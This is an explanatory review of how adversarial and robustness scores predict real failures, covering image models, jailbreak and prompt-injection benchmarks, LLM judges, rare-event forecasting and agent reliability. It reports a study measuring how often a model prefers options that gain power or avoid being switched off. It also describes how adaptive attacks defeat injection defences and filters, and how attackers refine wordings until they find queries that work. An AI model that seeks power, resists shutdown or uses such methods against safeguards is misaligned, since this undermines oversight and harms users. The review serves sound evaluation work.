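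For pictures that already contain noise, a theorem proves part of the link between adversarial scores and unprovoked errors. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the fraction of noisy pictures the model gets wrong, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the model's decision boundary. This applies when μ is below one half; above that, more than half of the noisy pictures are already errors. A developer who wants noisy pictures to be hard to attack therefore has to make errors in noise extremely rare. The theorem doesn't cover the clean picture to which the noise was added.

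Training experiments also support the link. Training CIFAR-10 networks on attacked images made them more accurate on noisy ones, and training on noisy images made them somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve accuracy under noise. However, a network for handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks without becoming more accurate under noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

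Adversarial examples need not resemble the mistakes a model makes on ordinary inputs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared the two on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true dividing line between categories, where people also found the answer difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting attacks to inputs that were realistic for the task cut the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and those that remained looked like ordinary errors on hard cases.

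The two findings are compatible because random noise and unrestricted attacks both produce pictures unlike those in the ordinary test. Attacks limited to realistic inputs may better predict ordinary failures, but the evidence for this comes from one artificial task, and it is hard to define which inputs are realistic in a real application.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

If the link between adversarial robustness and noise extended to accidental damage in general, adversarial training should also help with blur, fog and snow. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the accuracy of three networks, averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment is a method for varying training images, which its developers had tuned for clean accuracy.

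| Test images | Ordinary (%) | Attack-trained (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Attack training improved accuracy on eight of the 15 corruptions and reduced it on seven. Average accuracy across them rose by 3.7 points, although clean accuracy fell by nine. But the attack-trained network did worse on another common summary, which divides its error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error. It scored 108, against 100 for the ordinary network. This summary heavily penalises losses on easy corruptions, such as changes in brightness, where the ordinary network's error was 5% and the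 attack-trained network's was 13%. Both summaries weight the 15 corruptions equally, which is unlikely to match how often each occurs in a particular camera's images.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by separating each image's fine detail from its broad, gradual variation. Noise mainly disturbs the fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect the broad variation. Attack training seems to make a network ignore fine detail and depend more on the rest. To test this, they added noise confined to the broadest variations, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the attack-trained one. When the noise was confined to fine detail, the attack-trained network did much better than the ordinary one.

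The explanation doesn't always predict what training will do. When the researchers trained a network on noise with the same mix of fine and broad variation as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Gains on noise can also be fragile. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, and it classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly. It got only 10% right when the same pictures were saved as compressed JPEGs, which people can hardly tell apart from the originals.

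AutoAugment had the best average and the highest clean accuracy. For a system whose images will be accidentally corrupted in various ways, these results favour training on varied images over training on attacks. However, they come from one network of each type, tested on damage that researchers added by computer. On the natural shifts that Wenzel and colleagues studied, accuracy on corrupted images added almost no predictive information beyond clean accuracy, so higher accuracy on noisy images may not help much at a new hospital.

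### Retraining on the new task

Attack training can help when a developer retrains the network for a different task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and attack-trained ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets. When the researchers trained only a new final layer and left the rest of the network unchanged, the attack-trained networks did at least as well as the ordinary ones on all 12 datasets and scored 5.2 points higher on average. Most of that gain came from CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5%, and CIFAR-100, where it rose from 60.1% to 81.2%. When the researchers retrained the whole network, the average gain was only 0.8 points.

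The attack-trained networks' better results after retraining are surprising because these networks were less accurate on ImageNet. One scored 66.1% there and reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after full retraining, while an ordinary network with 77.3% on ImageNet reached 97.5%. The reason may be that attack training pushes networks towards features more like the ones people use, though Salman and colleagues leave the question open.

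The result doesn't justify picking the network with the highest robust accuracy, because the best strength of attack training varied a lot between datasets. For most of them it was at least ten times weaker than for CIFAR-10, and the researchers had to search for the right level each time. Clean accuracy still mattered. Among networks trained against attacks of the same strength, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for ordinary networks.

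The benefit seems to depend on having examples of the new task. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images from several sources and tested them, without retraining, on another source with the same categories. On all four datasets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, by 2 to 15 points on the original sources and by 5 to 17 points on the new one. The dataset with the largest loss on the original sources also had the largest loss on the new source. Robust accuracy on the new source rose from almost zero to between 4% and 57%.

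### Questions written to fool a model

For language models, the dispute has been about adversarially collected tests such as ANLI, in which a model must judge how one sentence relates to another. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the test, describes how paid participants tried to write examples that a model would misclassify but another person would get right. Even participants without expertise were very creative at finding weaknesses. The paper presents the resulting test as a lasting challenge, including for kinds of model that did not yet exist.

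Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that ordinary language benchmarks had serious faults. Models had reached or passed human scores on most of them, yet still failed simple tests of the same skills. But they argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly and have no mistakes in common. On a test made from the first model's ten mistakes, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%. Developers can then climb the ranking with a model that makes different mistakes but is no more accurate.

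The same method leaves out whatever the earlier model already did well, so a new model can lose a skill that users need every day without being penalised. Bowman and Dahl see more value in competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. They don't think collecting real questions solves the problem, because people ask a product only what they believe it can answer.

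Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested some of these objections with 18 models and four datasets. They removed questions from ordinary test sets if simple classifiers could usually answer them from one model's internal representation of the text. They repeated this with each of the 18 models as the filter and tested all the models on the remaining questions.

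Stronger filters made the tests harder, as intended. On one of the two datasets about how sentences relate, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45%, only slightly better than guessing, when the strongest model was used as the filter. The choice of filter also changed how the models ranked. The ranking became badly distorted on both sentence-relation datasets, while stronger models still tended to score higher on the two datasets about everyday reasoning. Models usually did especially badly when the filter was based on the same pre-trained model as they were. The filtered tests also contained an unusually large share of questions whose answers people disagreed about.

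Part of the instability may be chance, since small differences decide the ranking when every model is close to guessing. Phang and colleagues found similar signs of unfairness in ANLI and another test that people had written against a model, but considered two tests too few for a firm conclusion. They also did not rule out adversarial collection as a way to build tests.

ANLI has since ranked models better than these results might suggest. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues compared in 2024, ANLI scores correlated closely with general capability. The volunteers had written its questions against BERT and RoBERTa, two much older models, so none of the chat models had been a target. A test written against particular models may therefore become fairer as those models go out of date.

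A fair ranking still doesn't give the rate of failure in ordinary use, because the people who write or select the questions discard the information about how often each kind of question occurs. Developers could restore that information by weighting the questions with data on real use, but then they need a sample of real use anyway. In OpenAI's comparison, such a sample predicted the direction of large changes better than hard prompts did (92% against 54%).

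## How far adversarial scores can be trusted as measurements

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, so reported robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that finding the true value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does this in reasonable time as networks grow.

Reported accuracy under attack can exceed the true figure by more for one model than for another, which can change their ranking. Suppose models A and B both classify 100 unaltered images correctly. Permitted alterations could fool A on 60 of the images, and the tester's attack succeeds on 45 of these. B could be fooled on 50, and the attack succeeds on 48. The tester reports 55% for A and 52% for B, although the true figures are 40% and 50%.

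Most attacks on images follow the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A defence can spoil this calculation without removing any of the model's mistakes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this can happen by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by the same positive number leaves its decisions unchanged, but if the scores are large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. One published CIFAR-10 model had a gradient of zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant made the same attack work much better.

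### Defences that failed once attacks adapted

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had argued that all nine would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence under test, cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. These figures are for the defences alone, although some developers had combined theirs with training on attacked images. A network whose only defence was training on attacked images kept 47% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence's developer has to show that no attack can succeed, so one successful attack is enough to refute it.

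Stopping existing attacks is much easier than stopping attacks adapted to the defence. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares a defence that stops only existing attacks to a cipher that moves every letter 14 places along the alphabet instead of 13. The change defeats anyone who decodes by going back 13 places, but the cipher is no more secure, because a codebreaker can go back 14. Carlini also warns against comparing one defence's score on fixed attacks with another's on adaptive attacks, which was then the most common comparison in the literature.

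In response to these problems, Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each new model. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 points. They recommend it as a minimum test. RobustBench now uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes types of models that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust, such as those that respond randomly.

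The scores of the remaining image models seem fairly stable. An additional attack lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 models on an early version of the leaderboard by no more than 0.06 points. A quite different kind of attack might still lower them further.

### The same mistake with language models

Developers often test language model defences on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

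Two of the defences change the instructions around the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. Against filters that try to detect attacks, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for three filters and 71% of the time for a fourth, PIGuard.

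These rates don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how few resources that would take, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose the method they expected to work best against each one. They also kept most of the original tests, which differed between defences, so they warn against ranking the defences by these results.

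The study shows that a low attack success rate on old attacks can mean little. Claude Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate comes from a test that reused attacks from other models, the kind of test most of these 12 defences had passed. Fable 5.1 might also do well against attackers who study it, but we can't conclude that from this score.

### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rates are even harder to compare with each other than robust accuracies, partly because a model may give a harmful answer without any attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then altered by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The attacks added 7.57 percentage points, so reporting only the 18.65% would make them look more effective than they were.

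Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. The automated judge may also have failed to understand their replies. The results don't show which explanation is correct, and only the first would mean that the models resisted the attack.

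In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average increase was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop to 7.57 points in the new version as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. For the three smaller models in the new version, the increase was still about 21 points.

Adversarial scores also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. One was about how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which no company's rules would forbid on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model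 that gives helpful answers to permitted requests like these gets a worse safety score.

Many tests are also small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Technical settings add further variation. When the researchers ran one attack on one model with several reasonable setups that differed in details such as the numerical precision and the template around the user's message, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

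### Two per cent per attempt

If an attack has an independent 2% chance of success on every attempt, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts as

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.867

or about 87%. One developer could truthfully report 2% and another 87% for the same system and the same attack.

The calculation holds only if the attacker's chance of success is 2% on every task, but the chance can vary between tasks and still average 2%. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeds at least once.

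| How the 2% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% chance | 2.0 | 18.3 | 86.7 |
| Half the tasks have a 4% chance, the rest none | 2.0 | 16.8 | 49.2 |
| One task in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Published single-attempt averages don't show which row a system resembles. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how the chance of success varies between tasks before they forecast the result of many attempts. This variation can also change which of two attacks is more successful as the number of attempts grows. In one of their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was less successful on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

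Repeating a request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with more random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best jailbreak Chu and colleagues tested on this model, also with about 50 attempts, scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges, but a new attack that gets 50 attempts should at least beat 50 plain repetitions.

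### Judges that make mistakes

People can't read millions of replies, so researchers usually have another language model decide which attacks succeeded. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share u of the failures, the expected score is

measured rate = tα + u(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes a different mix of mistakes. One system scores 46%, with t = 0.76 and u = 0.16, and the other scores 60%, with t = 0.90 and u = 0.30. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the reason for this 14-point gap between equally safe systems.

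Errors of this size are realistic. Compared with human labels, the judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, the measured rate would have been at least 37.9% by the formula, but it was 18.65%. The judge's error rate must therefore depend heavily on which replies it grades, so the human-labelled sample can't be used to correct the overall score.

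*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels on replies from attacked models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were often little better than guessing. The test was unusually hard because people had labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But an attack's success rate depends on those flagged replies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

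False alarms are a bigger problem when the attacker gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, an attack that fails all 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts, and Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs this way.

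A judge can also make a defence look safer than it is. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a developer blocks every reply that the judge would flag as unsafe. The system then gets a perfect safety score, however many harmful replies the judge misses.

### Who is doing the attacking

Automated attacks are better than people at finding the worst alteration to an image, but people are still often better at attacking language models. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human figure partly reflects how many people tried. The competition on injected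 instructions shows how much that number matters, since only about 3% of attempts succeeded but every model failed at least once.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, that when an attack has a low success rate, it is harder to tell whether the attack was weak with language models than with image models. With images, testers can check an attack by removing all limits on it. The attacker could then replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. This check doesn't work with language models, because automated attacks often fail even without limits.

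### Proofs of robustness and what they cost

Certificates, which prove that no permitted alteration of an input changes the model's answer, give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 test images right, an attack fools it on 350 of them, and certificates cover another 400. The true robust accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 65%. Fooling the model on any of the remaining 250 images would lower the upper bound, and certifying any of them would raise the lower bound.

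Certificates are especially weak for models that weren't trained for certification, but training for it has its own drawback. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences couldn't yet match the measured robustness of attack-trained networks on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. Developers therefore had to choose between a guarantee and better results against known attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues note that most certification methods either don't work on large datasets or need far more computation. One common approach runs the model on many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common prediction, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

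Language models make both problems worse because they are much larger and the space of possible texts is vast. It is also less clear what to prove. A proof about an image classifier can cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, but jailbreak tests usually let the attacker write anything, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful reply. For now, chatbot developers have to rely on attacks, which give only an upper limit on robustness.

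### Clean benchmarks have faults too

Supporters of adversarial metrics can reply that clean scores also mislead. Test questions can leak into a language model's training data, and Rando and colleagues write that a held-out test set "no longer really exists" for these models. If a model can answer 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76%.

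Mistakes in the answer key also distort scores. If the key is wrong for 5% of questions, a model that is always right scores only 95%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. When the leading models are a point or two apart, either problem could determine which ranks first.

Adversarial tests can leak in the same way, because developers often use known attacks to build a defence and then test it on similar ones. Practising on old examples may still help a model answer new ordinary questions, but attackers can avoid whatever the developer practised on. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. Maple and colleagues keep their exact attacks secret partly for this reason.

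Adversarial scores can have much larger errors than clean accuracy. In the rebuilt ImageNet tests, the choice of pictures changed average clean accuracy by 14 points but hardly affected the ranking of the models. Adapting the attack changed MetaSecAlign's score by 94 points.

### What this means for prediction

An adversarial score depends on both the model and the effort put into attacking it. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model twice and compares the actions it takes. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Anyone using either figure as a forecast has to judge how much future attackers will know about the defence.

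The forecast also goes out of date. For a model that doesn't change, the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found can only fall as attacks improve, while its clean accuracy on a fixed test stays the same. Robustness scores on a public set of attacks can rise from one model to the next, because developers train newer models to resist those attacks. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, so last year's score may be for a model that is no longer available.

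Buyers should therefore give more weight to a high attack success rate than to a low one. If people have checked the successful replies, a rate of 96% shows that the system has a serious weakness, and better attacks would not change that finding. A rate of 2% shows only that particular testers, with a certain budget and number of attempts, seldom succeeded. A small difference between two low rates means even less. On 150 requests, 2% is three successes and 4% is six, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

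## Rare failures, repeated use and AI agents

A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can still mean failures every day, because a popular model answers far more queries than any test contains. The table shows the chance of at least one failure in n queries, using the earlier formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, when the probability q of failure is one in a million per query.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
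|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails on one query in a million, a developer who tests 1,000 queries will almost certainly see no failures. After release, a model that receives a million queries a day will fail about once a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the same example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and note that people send language models billions of queries a day, which at this rate would mean thousands of failures daily.

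Passing every test therefore puts only a loose limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is q, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After 1,000 passes, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but a rate just under that would still cause nearly 3,000 failures in a million queries. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

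The number of queries also affects how close ordinary use comes to the worst case. People who send a few hundred queries mostly see the model's typical behaviour. Each further query is another chance to hit an unusual input, so the worst failure anyone has seen is likely to be more severe as the total grows. With enough use, ordinary people will come across some of the inputs that an attacker would have looked for.

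### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. The method relies on variation in a model's replies to the same query. Besides judging whether a single reply is acceptable, a developer can estimate the probability that the query draws a bad reply, even if it is only one in ten thousand. The forecast takes four steps.

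1. Estimate this probability, p, for every test query. The developer can sample many replies or, if the bad output is one particular sentence, compute the probability that the model gives to it.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

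On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is one half and the developer has tested 1,000 queries.

| Level | −log₁₀ p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.000001% | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10% | Forecast |

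If the developer had sampled one reply to each test query, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the method predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that gets a bad reply 10% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws has a distribution that approaches one of three standard shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape mainly by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink with more training, so the case for their method depends on whether its forecasts are accurate.

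The fitted line also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n different queries:

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

This total equals the formula at the start of the section if every query has the same probability q of drawing a bad reply. Jones and colleagues found that the total could be high even when no single query had a high probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

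The main experiment used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the researchers measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to give a particular harmful answer. They then used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer in much larger samples.

Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, the figure was 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, whereas an unbiased method would do so half the time, so it tends to overestimate. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten,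 underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, even though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these larger errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was below 0.02. The line was fitted to only ten points, so it also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

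Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's whole replies to 10,000 queries. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would draw a harmful reply more often than not.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to provoke the model. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary jobs, for example in sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power or avoiding being switched off. They forecast the share of instructions that would make the model prefer that option, using tests in which none had. The average error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve. The researchers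 acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

Nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of a real release. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require six.

### Why an adapting attacker breaks the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Under that assumption, the fitted line describes how often a query of each kind turns up by chance. The simulated misusers in their experiment did not change their approach after a refusal.

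Real attackers search for queries that work rather than drawing them at random. Someone who tries fifty wordings, keeps the most promising and rewrites it may reach the invented example's 10% query after a few hundred attempts instead of 100,000. The attacker can then send it repeatedly or publish it for others to use. The forecast would be too low, and the size of the error couldn't be estimated from the test data. New users and new uses can also break the assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is running.

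They also point out that a search for failures can turn up inputs too rare ever to occur in use, or miss failures that do occur because it covered the wrong inputs. Sampling real use has limits too, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses precision when events are rare enough.

Later work by Angell and colleagues can do the first step of the forecast, estimating a query's probability of drawing a harmful reply, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), precise estimates for individual rare events could serve as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

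Angell and colleagues also found that the number of replies sampled per request can change which model looks safer. They sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and Qwen to 63.9%. Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

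*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method beyond language models and trains agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst result on a larger set. This makes the risk easier to forecast but does not necessarily reduce it.

### Scattered and fixed failures

An agent often does the same job many times, so its owner needs to know more than its average success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time. Its failures may be scattered, with a 10% chance of failure on every task, or fixed, so that it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If pₜ is its chance of success on task t, the chance of k successes in a row on a task chosen at random from T tasks is

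(1/T) Σₜ pₜᵏ

| Outcome | Scattered failures | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Five successes in a row on the same task | 59% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts at the same task | 99.999% | 90% |
| Success on five different tasks, once each | 59% | 59% |

Fixed failures are easier to manage if the owner can identify the affected tasks and give them to a person. Scattered failures are easier to manage when someone can easily check the result, as with a program that must pass a set of tests, because the agent can try again. Retrying doesn't help if nobody checks the result, as with a refund that goes straight to a customer. An accuracy score based on one attempt at each task is 90% whether the failures are fixed or scattered.

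Researchers can tell the two apart by repeating every task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, some runs or none. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt counted as a success only if the company's records were correct at the end. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

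| Model | Success on one attempt (%) | Success on all 20 attempts (%) | Share of successes from tasks it never failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 | 21 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are only one percentage point apart on single attempts, but Astra solved 47% of the tasks every time, compared with 18% for Kimi. Kimi's failures were still partly concentrated on particular tasks, since with a 57.4% chance on every task it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a test that allowed retries would make it look far more reliable than customers would find it.

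Many failed attempts ended normally, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A user who saw only the agent's closing message might not have noticed the failure.

### Fifteen models under ordinary disturbance

In the broadest study of this kind, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released the models between early 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, keeping 26 airline tasks after excluding 24 with known errors.

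Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users, and made tool calls fail with 20% probability. They changed the format of the data the tools returned, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed. In the earlier example, the agent with fixed failures would score 1 and the agent with scattered failures would score 0.64. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after outside readers spotted the error.

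Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some still did worse when tasks were reworded, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because τ-bench's customer service tools allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, whereas an agent that misreads one of GAIA's open-ended questions may pursue a completely different search.

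The gap between accuracy and reliability looks larger than it is because the two scales differ. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails every time gets the maximum score for consistency, so even poor agents start with a high reliability score. The least accurate agent had better outcome consistency than ten of the other 14.

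Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, so a buyer who knows an agent's accuracy can already predict most of its overall reliability score. This is partly because the overall score includes the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues found to follow accuracy closely among language models. The individual measures are more informative, since accuracy has a correlation of 0.43 with outcome consistency and only 0.12 with resistance to rewording. Scores for resistance to rewording run from 0.76 to 0.96, and a score of 0.76 means roughly that the agent lost a quarter of its accuracy when someone rephrased the task. Fifteen agents are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but they suggest that buyers should look at the separate scores instead of the total.

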